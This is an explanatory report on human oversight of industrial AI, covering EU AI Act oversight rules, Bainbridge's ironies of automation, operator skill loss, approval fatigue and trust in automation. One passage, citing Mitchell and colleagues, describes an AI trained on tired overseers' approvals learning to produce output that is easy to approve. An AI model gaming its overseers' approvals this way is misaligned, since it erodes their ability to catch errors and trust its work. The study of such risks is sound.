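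Ben Green made the best-known objection to this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people can reliably combine their own judgment with an algorithm's to reach better decisions than either would alone. People follow wrong outputs and override right ones. Requiring oversight may then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. It is also ironic that organisations bring in AI to outperform human experts and then appoint the same experts to check it. Green wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do it.

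Green was writing about government, where an official may have to judge a forecast of what someone will do. The casting inspector has the part in her hand, and it is either cracked or sound, so the second premise is stronger in her case. But officials often have more than the four seconds she has, so the first premise is weaker on the production line than in a government office.

Sterz and colleagues reply that critics shouldn't reject oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective. They point to cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and to ways of making this more likely. For example, they cite research on diagnostic aids in process control to argue that people who see the system's errors during training can get better at spotting them later.

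Conformal prediction can also change what the person has to check. The program gives a set of possible answers, designed to contain the right one with at least a chosen probability. At the casting station, the set might contain only "pass", only "reject", or both. The program would sort the castings with a single answer, and the inspector would examine those with two. Sterz and colleagues report that, for certain tasks, people and software together decided more accurately when the person chose only from the proposed set.

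This would spare the inspector most of her 900 checks, but with the probability set at 99%, up to nine castings an hour could still go to the wrong bin unchecked. The guarantee also assumes that today's castings resemble the ones used to set up the system. A dirty lens would break that assumption, and the screen would show no warning.

Green and his critics both want evidence, and they differ mainly on who has to produce it and when. Green's position seems safer for a plant because testing is fairly cheap. The plant could decide what catch rate would be good enough, then plant bad castings and find out within weeks how many errors the inspectors catch. If the inspectors fall short, the plant needs a slower line or a better program, and the override button did not justify accepting the current program.

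### What managers say about overseeing AI

Salgado-Criado interviewed ten managers in Spain between March and May 2023, for about an hour each. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers, and included three data science directors, three operations managers and a human resources manager. For comparison, he also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist. None of the ten managers was an operator or worked in a factory, so their answers show how managers organise oversight.

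He grouped what they said under five headings: how much the decisions matter, what goals the oversight serves, how complex the system is, what skills the overseer has, and the organisation's culture, including who is held accountable for mistakes.

Much of the oversight they described had little to do with errors. A retail chain's pricing algorithm maximised margins, but store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so someone had to change the model. A hotel company's algorithm chose photographs that sold rooms well but clashed with the brand's image, so the marketing team adjusted it. Both algorithms worked as designed, and people intervened because they wanted something else. A kiln program that minimises fuel use could need the same kind of correction in a week when the plant is short of cement, and an operator who looks only for malfunctions would miss that need.

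The managers also said that scrutiny depends on how long a model has been in use and how fast the system works. When a model is new, overseers examine many cases in detail and may trust it too little. Once it has proved reliable, they check summary figures instead and risk no longer questioning it. A hotel chain that sets a price for every room type, rate and future date can't have a person check every price, so people review only those the system flags. For fast systems, the managers relied on automatic alarms and containment, and people redesigned the model afterwards.

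In every case the managers described, a human held the oversight role, mainly because the company wanted somebody to be accountable. Sterz and colleagues give a different reason for human oversight, and the reason could affect whom a company appoints. A company that only wants someone to answer for errors has no need to look for the person with the most knowledge and time, as it would if it wanted the errors caught. Salgado-Criado himself warns that putting a person in the loop purely to carry responsibility is a basic design flaw, because it can hide who really made the decision.

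The interviews took place before most companies had AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Only the managers in banking said they were responsible for applications that EU law treats as high-risk. Managers of a chemical plant might well give safety more weight than these managers did.

### What happened when experts had to oversee instead of do

People who move into oversight have usually done the job themselves, and they may find it hard to stop doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three students or researchers in computer science or psychology who had marked student work before. The participants had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI had given to 82 test answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed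 paper versions of a better screen.

Most participants began by regrading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups found this inefficient, and several participants felt frustrated, bored or useless. Some later proposed checking only the answers they expected the AI to grade poorly, such as unusual ones or those given no points or full points. Others wanted to focus on students who might fail because of a grading mistake.

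That last choice shows how people's intentions affect what they notice. One participant felt bad about taking away points that a student would otherwise have kept, and another thought that too many points did no harm. Such graders would tend to catch marks that were too harsh but miss those that were too generous. An inspector who dislikes scrapping a colleague's work could develop the same bias, which would show up as a low reject rate.

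Faas and colleagues found that participants had four needs: to understand their role, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other people or with the AI. In their designs, two groups removed the "accept" and "reject" buttons beside each test, because the buttons drew them back into grading, and left only a button to finish the task. One group wanted confidence levels, so that they could start where they were most needed.

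The researchers then matched these needs with SMART, a model of work design that describes good work as stimulating, giving people mastery and autonomy, connecting them with others, and making tolerable demands. They arrived at twelve points for designers to consider, such as variety in the skills overseers use, feedback on the effect of their interventions, and some freedom over when and how they check the system.

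The researchers expect these points to apply in other fields, but some would be harder to act on with a paced line. Graders can put a difficult answer aside and return to it, whereas the casting is gone in four seconds. Some participants wanted the AI to seem more like a colleague, but the researchers warn that this may bias the overseer. The study had only twelve participants and one short task, so it can't show how common these reactions are. Its first finding is probably the most useful for industry. If a company tells experienced inspectors to oversee the AI and changes nothing else, they may go on inspecting, even though the line now moves too fast for that.

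### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the 2024 text quoted by Sterz and colleagues, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use and so prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

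- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover causal power and epistemic access well, self-control to some extent, and intentions very little. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list mentions the system's output but not its input. The inspector who wipes the lens knows something important about the input, and a plant could satisfy the wording without teaching her successor what she knows.

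In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act requires a person who can override the system, while existing arrangements penalise that person. She offers more argument than evidence, but the throughput bonus at the casting station would be an example of such an arrangement.

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure and employment. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a component can also be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever purpose its maker states.

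In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's dates and its treatment of machines through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation dates from 8 July, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason, that applying both laws together might lead to overlaps. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to AI safety components in machines. Some legal summaries still list machinery among the products whose high-risk rules start in August 2028, which can easily mislead plant managers.

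The European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing of October 2026 gives the dates now in force for the remaining high-risk systems. The table applies them to industrial examples.

| System | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vision program that sorts castings for quality | Usually not high-risk | None |
| Safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
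| Warehouse software that monitors workers' performance, or assigns tasks by their behaviour | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of another regulated product, such as some pressure equipment | Can be high-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine, such as a forklift's automatic brake | Outside the Act's direct high-risk requirements | Replacement rules due by August 2028 |

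The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. The French occupational-risk body Eurogip notes that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full, and that manufacturers may meanwhile use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. By October 2026, however, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management, according to the Parliament's briefing.

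*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) presents the view of the European Trade Union Confederation. The confederation argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection that the law leaves out, and it wants the Commission to act well before the deadline. As a trade union body, it has a side in this dispute, but the gap in the law is real. Someone unfamiliar with the law would expect Article 14 to apply to industrial AI such as a forklift that has to recognise pedestrians.

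The casting inspector's program falls outside these rules because it affects quality and cost, and is neither a safety component nor a use listed in Annex III. If the plant used her overrides to rate her performance, the software used for the rating could well become high-risk. The law would then require human oversight of the ratings, but it still wouldn't require the plant to give her more time to inspect each casting.

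### Who takes the blame

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system that they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in these cases the person protects the technology, and the company behind it, from the consequences of failure. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators.

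An industrial log can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. If a cracked casting reaches a customer, the log shows that the program passed it and the inspector on duty didn't object, but not that she had four seconds to do so. Hers is the only name on the record, although on Sterz and colleagues' account she wasn't morally responsible for that casting, because she couldn't have known about the crack.

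Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes by hand just in time. Nothing in the vehicle records whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, so if the driver had been slower, he could not have shown that the failure began elsewhere. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy such systems.

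Overseers also form their own view of their responsibility, and the design of the screen can change it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the participant had to take over. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all.

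An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or one of the actions. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure before they rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's.

Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other three groups, and felt that they had contributed less to it and had known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly either. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI's responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between the groups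 with one and six options.

Performance followed a similar pattern. People with one option chose correctly more often and decided faster, as expected when the AI had left them only the correct action. Narrowing six options to two did not significantly improve performance. Safety improved only when the person had no actions left to choose between, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human in such a case at all. Participants could still reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions.

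The researchers find the result somewhat encouraging because it suggests that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, provided that a meaningful choice remains. But nobody could have prevented the crash in the tenth round, so by the standard of causal power nobody was responsible for it. People with several buttons still felt more responsible than people with one, so their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on how much choice they appeared to have. A company could exploit this, even by accident, by giving operators two buttons that make no difference. Faas and colleagues themselves warn against such pseudo-choices.

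The participants were not drone operators and no real drone crashed, so the size of the effect may be different in a control room. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, while Elish wrote about whom others blame. An operator who can only press "approve" may feel little responsibility and still lose her job over the result. Another may accept blame she doesn't deserve because she had a second button, even if pressing it would have been useless. An investigator could guard against both by establishing how much time the operator had, what she could have known and which of her options would have worked, before asking why she didn't intervene.

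## Whether operators can take control when the AI fails

A procedure can authorize an operator to switch off an AI and run the equipment herself without making her able to do it. She also needs time, a fairly good idea of what the process is doing, and enough skill to run it by hand. A plant can erode all of these without changing the procedure. Her ability is also much harder to check than her authority. An auditor can check her authority by reading the job description and pressing the button, but her ability shows only when something goes wrong or someone simulates a failure.

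Operators of AI systems that work well tend to be the least prepared to take over, because they may go a year without touching the controls. Having to correct a poor system every hour keeps operators in practice.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers conventional automation in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. Designers can only automate what they know how to specify, so operators keep the remaining tasks. They also gain the new duties of watching the automation and taking over if it fails.

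Taking over requires skill in handling the process. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators make it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent a long time watching may handle the process like a beginner and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Because something has already gone wrong, the operator probably also has to take unusual actions, which require more skill than an ordinary shift does.

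Operators also have to work out what is wrong. Bainbridge argued that people build up the knowledge needed for this by using it and seeing what happens, and that they recall it less easily the less they use it. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations wouldn't have.

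Even a skilled operator needs to know the present state of the process. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for at most about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. One traditional way to keep operators attentive was to make them write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

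Her most serious objection is that even an operator who paid perfect attention could only judge whether the computer's result seems acceptable. The computer uses more measurements and works faster, so the operator can't repeat its calculation in real time. Ben Green later made a similar objection to appointing people to check a system that was brought in to outperform them. A trained model is even harder to check, because it may have no rules that an engineer could read afterwards.

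The point about skill is stronger than the point about attention, because staying alert does not replace practice. The half-hour limit on attention comes from tasks in which people stare at a display that hardly changes, and control-room operators usually have other things to do. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, but she concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs operators to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

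*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, repeats her point that monitors can't be unskilled, because they wouldn't know what to look for and couldn't take over effectively. A plant that uses AI to replace skilled operators with cheaper ones is therefore losing the people it would most need when the AI fails.

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. This is only an anecdote, but running the plant by hand was also a sensible way to stay in practice, and the managers who prevented it may have left their operators less able to take over if the automation failed.

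### How an operator loses track of a distillation column

Situation awareness means knowing what state the process is in, what that state means and what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley proposed these three levels, which MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) lists as perception, comprehension and projection. Automation can weaken each of them while every important number on the screen looks normal.

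A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the bottom of the column through a bank of tubes, and the liquid with the lower boiling point rises as vapour and condenses at the top. Suppose an AI adjusts the steam valve to keep the product 99% pure while an operator watches. Over several weeks, dirt builds up on the tubes and less heat gets through.

1. In the first week, the AI opens the valve from 60% to 70% to make up for the lost heat. The purity stays at 99%, so the number that the operator cares about most doesn't move.
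2. By the end of the third week, the valve is 90% open. The reading is on her screen, but she has no particular reason to look at it. If she had been moving the valve by hand, she would have noticed that she kept having to open it.
3. She eventually glances at the reading and assumes that the column is receiving more liquid than usual. She has perceived the change but misunderstood it.
4. She therefore doesn't work out that the valve, which is opening by ten percentage points a week, will be fully open in another week.
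5. The valve reaches 100%. The next time the flow into the column rises, the AI has no more heat to add, and the purity drops. An alarm sounds, and she takes over a column that has been in trouble for a month.

The operator has had full authority the whole time. A week earlier she could have had the tubes cleaned, but now she has to cut the flow quickly, and she hasn't run the column by hand since the spring.

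Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. The name is slightly confusing, because in the formal sense she was still on the loop.

Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automation should also watch for unusual movements in the process, and that it should fail obviously. In this example, a warning when the valve passed 80% would probably have been enough. A learned controller could make the trend harder to spot, because it might spread its corrections over several valves, none of which moves far enough to look odd.

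Whether operators can take control after an alarm depends mostly on how fast the failure unfolds and whether it is safe to stop the process. Bainbridge thought that a process should shut itself down if stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. Operators can shut down a process by hand if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. In cases between these, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

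Bainbridge also suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift. Where that is impossible, she thought simulator practice was essential. But no simulator can include a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general problem-solving. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

A research report for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, examines a more flexible remedy called adaptive automation, which changes the degree of automation in real time, for example when the operator's workload rises or her performance drops. Researchers have proposed it to counter lost awareness, complacency and fading skills. But if the system only takes work away from operators when they are struggling, they will get even less practice in handling difficult moments. It would also have to return work to them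 when things are quiet.

### What the experiments found

Bainbridge offered an argument and some examples, but few measurements. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea more broadly by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage, such as analysing information, or took on later stages, such as choosing an action.

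The original studies rarely reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower score, and 0 if there is no overall pattern. They then averaged the values across experiments.

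More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing an action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments, since the other four have no score for a return to manual work.

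If the pattern holds, an operator who approves each set point an advisory AI recommends can still lose the practice in deciding that seems to help people recover, because the AI has already chosen the action. A display that explained the state of the column and left her to choose the set point would preserve more of that practice. Hall et al. (2023) found something loosely similar with nuclear operators, where on-screen procedures that showed plant indicators but had no built-in controls brought some performance benefits.

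The pooled evidence is limited because most participants were students, and only three of the experiments used experts at the task. The averages also show how consistently recovery got worse but not by how much, so a plant manager couldn't use them to tell whether a takeover would last ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room and behaviour. The automation was a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. Crews worked without it and with three increasing degrees of support, with eight crews in each condition. When a failure occurred, a valve didn't close.

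| Measure | Pooled experiments (2014) | Nuclear simulator (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better with more automation (16 experiments, tau +0.51) | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | Worse (9 experiments, tau −0.34) | No effect found |
| Workload | Lower (12 experiments, tau −0.24) | No effect found |
| Situation awareness | Worse (11 experiments, tau −0.29) | Better |

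Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind the 2014 analysis, replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the procedure system never failed. It kept working normally while the crews dealt with a broken valve.

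That objection explains much of the difference between the results. The pooled experiments tested how people cope when the automation fails, while the nuclear trial tested how they cope with broken equipment when the automation still works. More automation could easily make the first task harder and the second easier. The nuclear trial is still relevant, because a plant manager needs to know how operators handle stuck valves at least as much as how they handle computer breakdowns.

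The fouled column differs somewhat from both cases, because the automation keeps working while the equipment deteriorates, and its corrections mask the deterioration. A procedure assistant is unlikely to mask a fault this way, because it guides people through steps and doesn't correct for faults without their knowledge. Crews who did well with the assistant might still have missed a slow drift that a controller was compensating for.

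The researchers also disagree about how to measure situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had crews fill in a questionnaire after each scenario about which process readings were important. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The column operator would score well on such a questionnaire if she marked the steam valve as important, even if she didn't know it was 90% open.

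Wickens and colleagues also point out that the trial didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. They add that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there is none.

Jamieson and Skraaning had previously argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which makes it hard to predict behaviour in one from experiments on the other. Students who spend an hour on a simplified control task are certainly very different from a trained crew who know their plant. But if Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the manager of a chemical plant is also limited in what they can learn from a nuclear trial.

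With more automation, the crews reported in their own ratings more of the difficulties associated with being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' performance hadn't changed, while Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more. They seem worth taking seriously, because skilled operators can keep their performance steady by working harder or putting off less urgent tasks, and they would notice that they had less spare capacity before their performance dropped.

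*Impact of Automation*, a study of railway signallers by Balfe et al., had results more favourable to automation. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both disruption and normal running, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. Balfe et al. thought a middle level could provide much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

Experiments of either kind may overestimate how well operators would do at work. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and catch later ones more easily, and most experiments include several failures in a single session, while the column operator might meet one a year. But real operators can learn over months when to expect trouble, which participants can't do if the experimenter makes the failures random. The trade-off is plausible enough for a plant to plan for, but nobody has reliably measured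 its size in a working control room.

### Plants where AI runs the equipment

In early 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days in a row. The AI used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. It adjusted the valves directly, a job experienced staff had done by hand because conventional controllers couldn't manage it. The business then became part of ENEOS Materials, which adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

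The companies reported that the AI kept the product within specification, saved energy, and reduced operators' mental stress because they no longer had to enter adjustments around the clock. The claim about stress is plausible, since adjusting valves through the night is tiring, but it comes from a supplier and an employer. The companies' account doesn't show what the operators would tell an outsider, or how quickly they could take back control of the column.

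The staff were also in a good position to take over, because they had been running the column by hand until the trial began. Thirty-five days is long enough to show that an AI can hold a column steady, but too short for operators to lose much skill. A harder test would be to have operators who had never run the column themselves take over some years later.

Closed-loop AI typically controls one part of a plant during normal running, so operators still start the plant up, handle disturbances elsewhere and decide when to switch the AI off. Bainbridge described a similar division in 1983, in which automation might handle normal operation and shutdown while operators handled start-up and abnormal conditions.

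*Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023) cites a 2022 study of ferry operators who had recently been introduced to automated navigation. The operators felt that they were moving into a backup role of "button-pressing", which led to boredom and complacency. This doesn't necessarily contradict the report of reduced stress at the chemical plant, because an operator could be relieved at first to stop adjusting valves and still be bored a year later.

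Vatn and colleagues interviewed 14 experts involved in design, who worked in or with industries such as oil and gas, shipping and aviation. They also mentioned boredom and described control rooms where new systems are added one at a time. One expert said that adding a support system is much easier than changing what is already in operation. Another described many automated systems with different logic on different screens. An operator who takes over from one AI may therefore need to know how several other systems will react.

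### From approving to watching

Companies often plan to introduce AI in stages. The operator first approves each action (a human in the loop) and, once everyone has gained confidence, only watches (a human on the loop). In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) report hearing versions of this plan in interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The practitioners worked in fields such as telecoms, defence, car manufacturing, banking and energy. Nearly all treated a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop.

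A consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. Others had less freedom to reduce human involvement. One bank required a human in the loop for every AI system, and a defence practitioner said that national law kept humans responsible for lethal decisions, however capable the technology was.

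These interviews, from a study of generative AI in software engineering, show what senior technical people intend. The interviewees were mostly architects, consultants and technical leads. None was interviewed as a control-room operator, so their expectations don't show whether operators feel ready to be "released".

The staged plan is more cautious than switching to closed-loop control on the first day, and the approval period can reveal faults with little harm. Its weakness is that a good record might justify letting the AI act alone but does not show whether the operator could still step in after a year of watching.

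Even a perfect record in a trial may not show that the AI is reliable enough. Suppose the column operator has approved 1,000 set-point changes in a row, and all of them were sound. By a standard statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An AI that changes the set point every five minutes makes about 2,000 changes a week, so as many as six a week could be bad after the trial. That might be acceptable if each mistake wastes a little steam, but not if a single one could flood the column.

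The calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the trial and that the operator would have spotted a bad change. If she had started approving changes without checking them, the record would show only that no visible problems had occurred.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this kind of decline is to be expected, because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who have to approve one request after another as an AI agent works through a task develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill and awareness needed to spot a mistake.

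Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers supervising coding agents tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its AI on people's approvals, tired overseers will reward output that is easy to approve, and the AI may then produce more of it. A column controller trained only on purity and energy use would avoid this problem, but an advisory system that learns from operators' clicks might not.

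If they are right, the staged plan partly defeats its own purpose, because months of approvals build confidence in the AI while eroding the skills of the person who will have to watch it. Some of the people Bosch and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. The practitioner from the bank said that employees who let AI think for them lose the ability to evaluate its output. Another, who worked in financial analytics, said that AI made senior engineers more productive and junior ones less effective, which could leave a company short of experts later. Bainbridge had reported much the same concern about the successors of manual operators.

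*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from programming, writing and chatbots. Its slogan also goes further than that evidence, because much of the research concerns people who let AI do their work, not people who check the AI's work. An operator who writes down her own choice of set point before seeing the AI's recommendation oversees the system and practises her skill at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this technique, so their argument applies best to operators who passively approve what the AI recommends.

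They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as the plan unfolds. The objection is a bit stronger in a control room, where operators have worked with automation for decades and may have simulators and formal training. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and reply that using these takes time and attention, and that people are losing the attention they need.

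Another objection is that AI will become reliable enough to make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet. For a single piece of industrial equipment, however, the objection can hold even if the AI is imperfect. If a column can shut itself down safely and cheaply, the plant may not need an operator who can rescue it within seconds. Installing the automatic shutdown would be better than keeping a takeover procedure that nobody could carry out.

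Where operators must take over, many of the remedies are familiar. Mitchell and colleagues suggest regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and breaks. They also suggest inserting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. A plant could avoid most of this conflict between testing and trust by telling operators that it runs tests and keeping the serious ones in the simulator. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge overseers' performance.

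The underwater-vehicle consultant had seen a team give a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. During a later trial in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The consultant still believed in autonomy, but he blamed the team for skipping the tests. The vehicle's earlier successes were little evidence of how it would behave with more autonomy.

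A plant could test its operators as carefully as it tests the AI. Before operators switch from approving the AI's changes to watching it run the column, trainers could simulate a fouled heater without telling the crews, let the AI compensate for it, and measure how long crews take to notice and whether they can stabilise the column by hand. They could repeat the test after a year of watching, with a different fault so that nobody recognises it. If the crews have become slower, the plant could bring back some manual running or return to approvals in which the operator chooses a set point first. If they still can't recover the column in time, the plant should stop counting on them as a safeguard, even if the procedure gives them authority to take over.

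## What operators trust and why

An operator who can take over from an AI still has to decide whether to do it, and she can't check everything first. The operator of the distillation column has no time to repeat the controller's calculation whenever it moves the steam valve, so she relies partly on her expectation that the controller will keep the product pure. Researchers call this expectation trust.

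The best-known definition comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which draws on research about trust between people as well as trust in machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". If the column operator could predict the controller perfectly, or if a spoiled batch cost nothing, she would not need to trust it. The goals are her own, which may differ from the plant's. A warehouse worker might trust the task software to get the lorries loaded on time but not to leave her enough time for a break.

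Many researchers write about trust without defining it. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST AND TRUSTWORTHINESS FROM HUMAN-CENTERED PERSPECTIVE IN HRI*, reviewed 34 papers on trust in robots. Ten gave no definition, and only six used Lee and See's.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance and obedience

Some definitions treat trust as a willingness to take a risk, or even as the act of taking it. Lee and See separate trust from both, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The column operator believes that the controller has held the purity steady for a month. She expects it to go on doing so, which is trust. She intends to leave it running overnight, and leaving it running is reliance. Her workload or her confidence in her own skill can also affect whether she relies on it. A researcher who counts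 leaving the controller on as trust can't tell a trusting operator from one who is too busy to switch it off.

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust in the task at hand. When damp settles on the lens at the casting station, the inspection program becomes less trustworthy within minutes. An inspector who hasn't noticed the damp trusts the program as much as before, so her trust calibration, the match between her trust and the program's trustworthiness, gets worse.

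People can trust a system and still not rely on it. Suppose a kiln operator trusts an AI that recommends settings, but a blockage gives her 40 seconds to act and reading the recommendation takes a minute. She acts without it. Lee and See mention that operators may lack the time to use automation they trust, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

Workers who don't trust a system at all can appear to rely on it because they have to obey it. For example, a warehouse worker's headset may send her to a shelf that she is fairly sure is empty. The software times every task and counts skipped ones against her, so she goes anyway and is logged as following every instruction.

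Accepting a system means agreeing to have it as part of one's work, which is different from trusting it. A technician may welcome a vibration monitor because it saves her a climb to a noisy fan every morning, yet doubt its estimates of how long the fan will last. An experienced inspector may trust a vision program to be right but not want it in the plant, because she expects to lose her job to it.

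### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the reasons people trust a system into three kinds, following earlier work by Lee and Moray. **Performance** is what the system does, including its past record. **Process** is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are now using it for that.

A technician may believe a warning about a pump because the last five warnings were right. She may also believe it because she knows that a worn bearing vibrates at certain frequencies and that the software looks for them, or because she knows that the supplier designed the software for this type of pump and that the plant bought it to prevent breakdowns.

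Each of these reasons can fail separately. The five correct warnings may all have concerned a different pump. The method may work badly on a pump whose speed keeps changing. The plant may start using the warnings to argue that it needs fewer technicians, which could weaken her trust even if every prediction is accurate. Lee and See cite research on organisations in which trust suffered especially when managers' actions contradicted their stated intentions.

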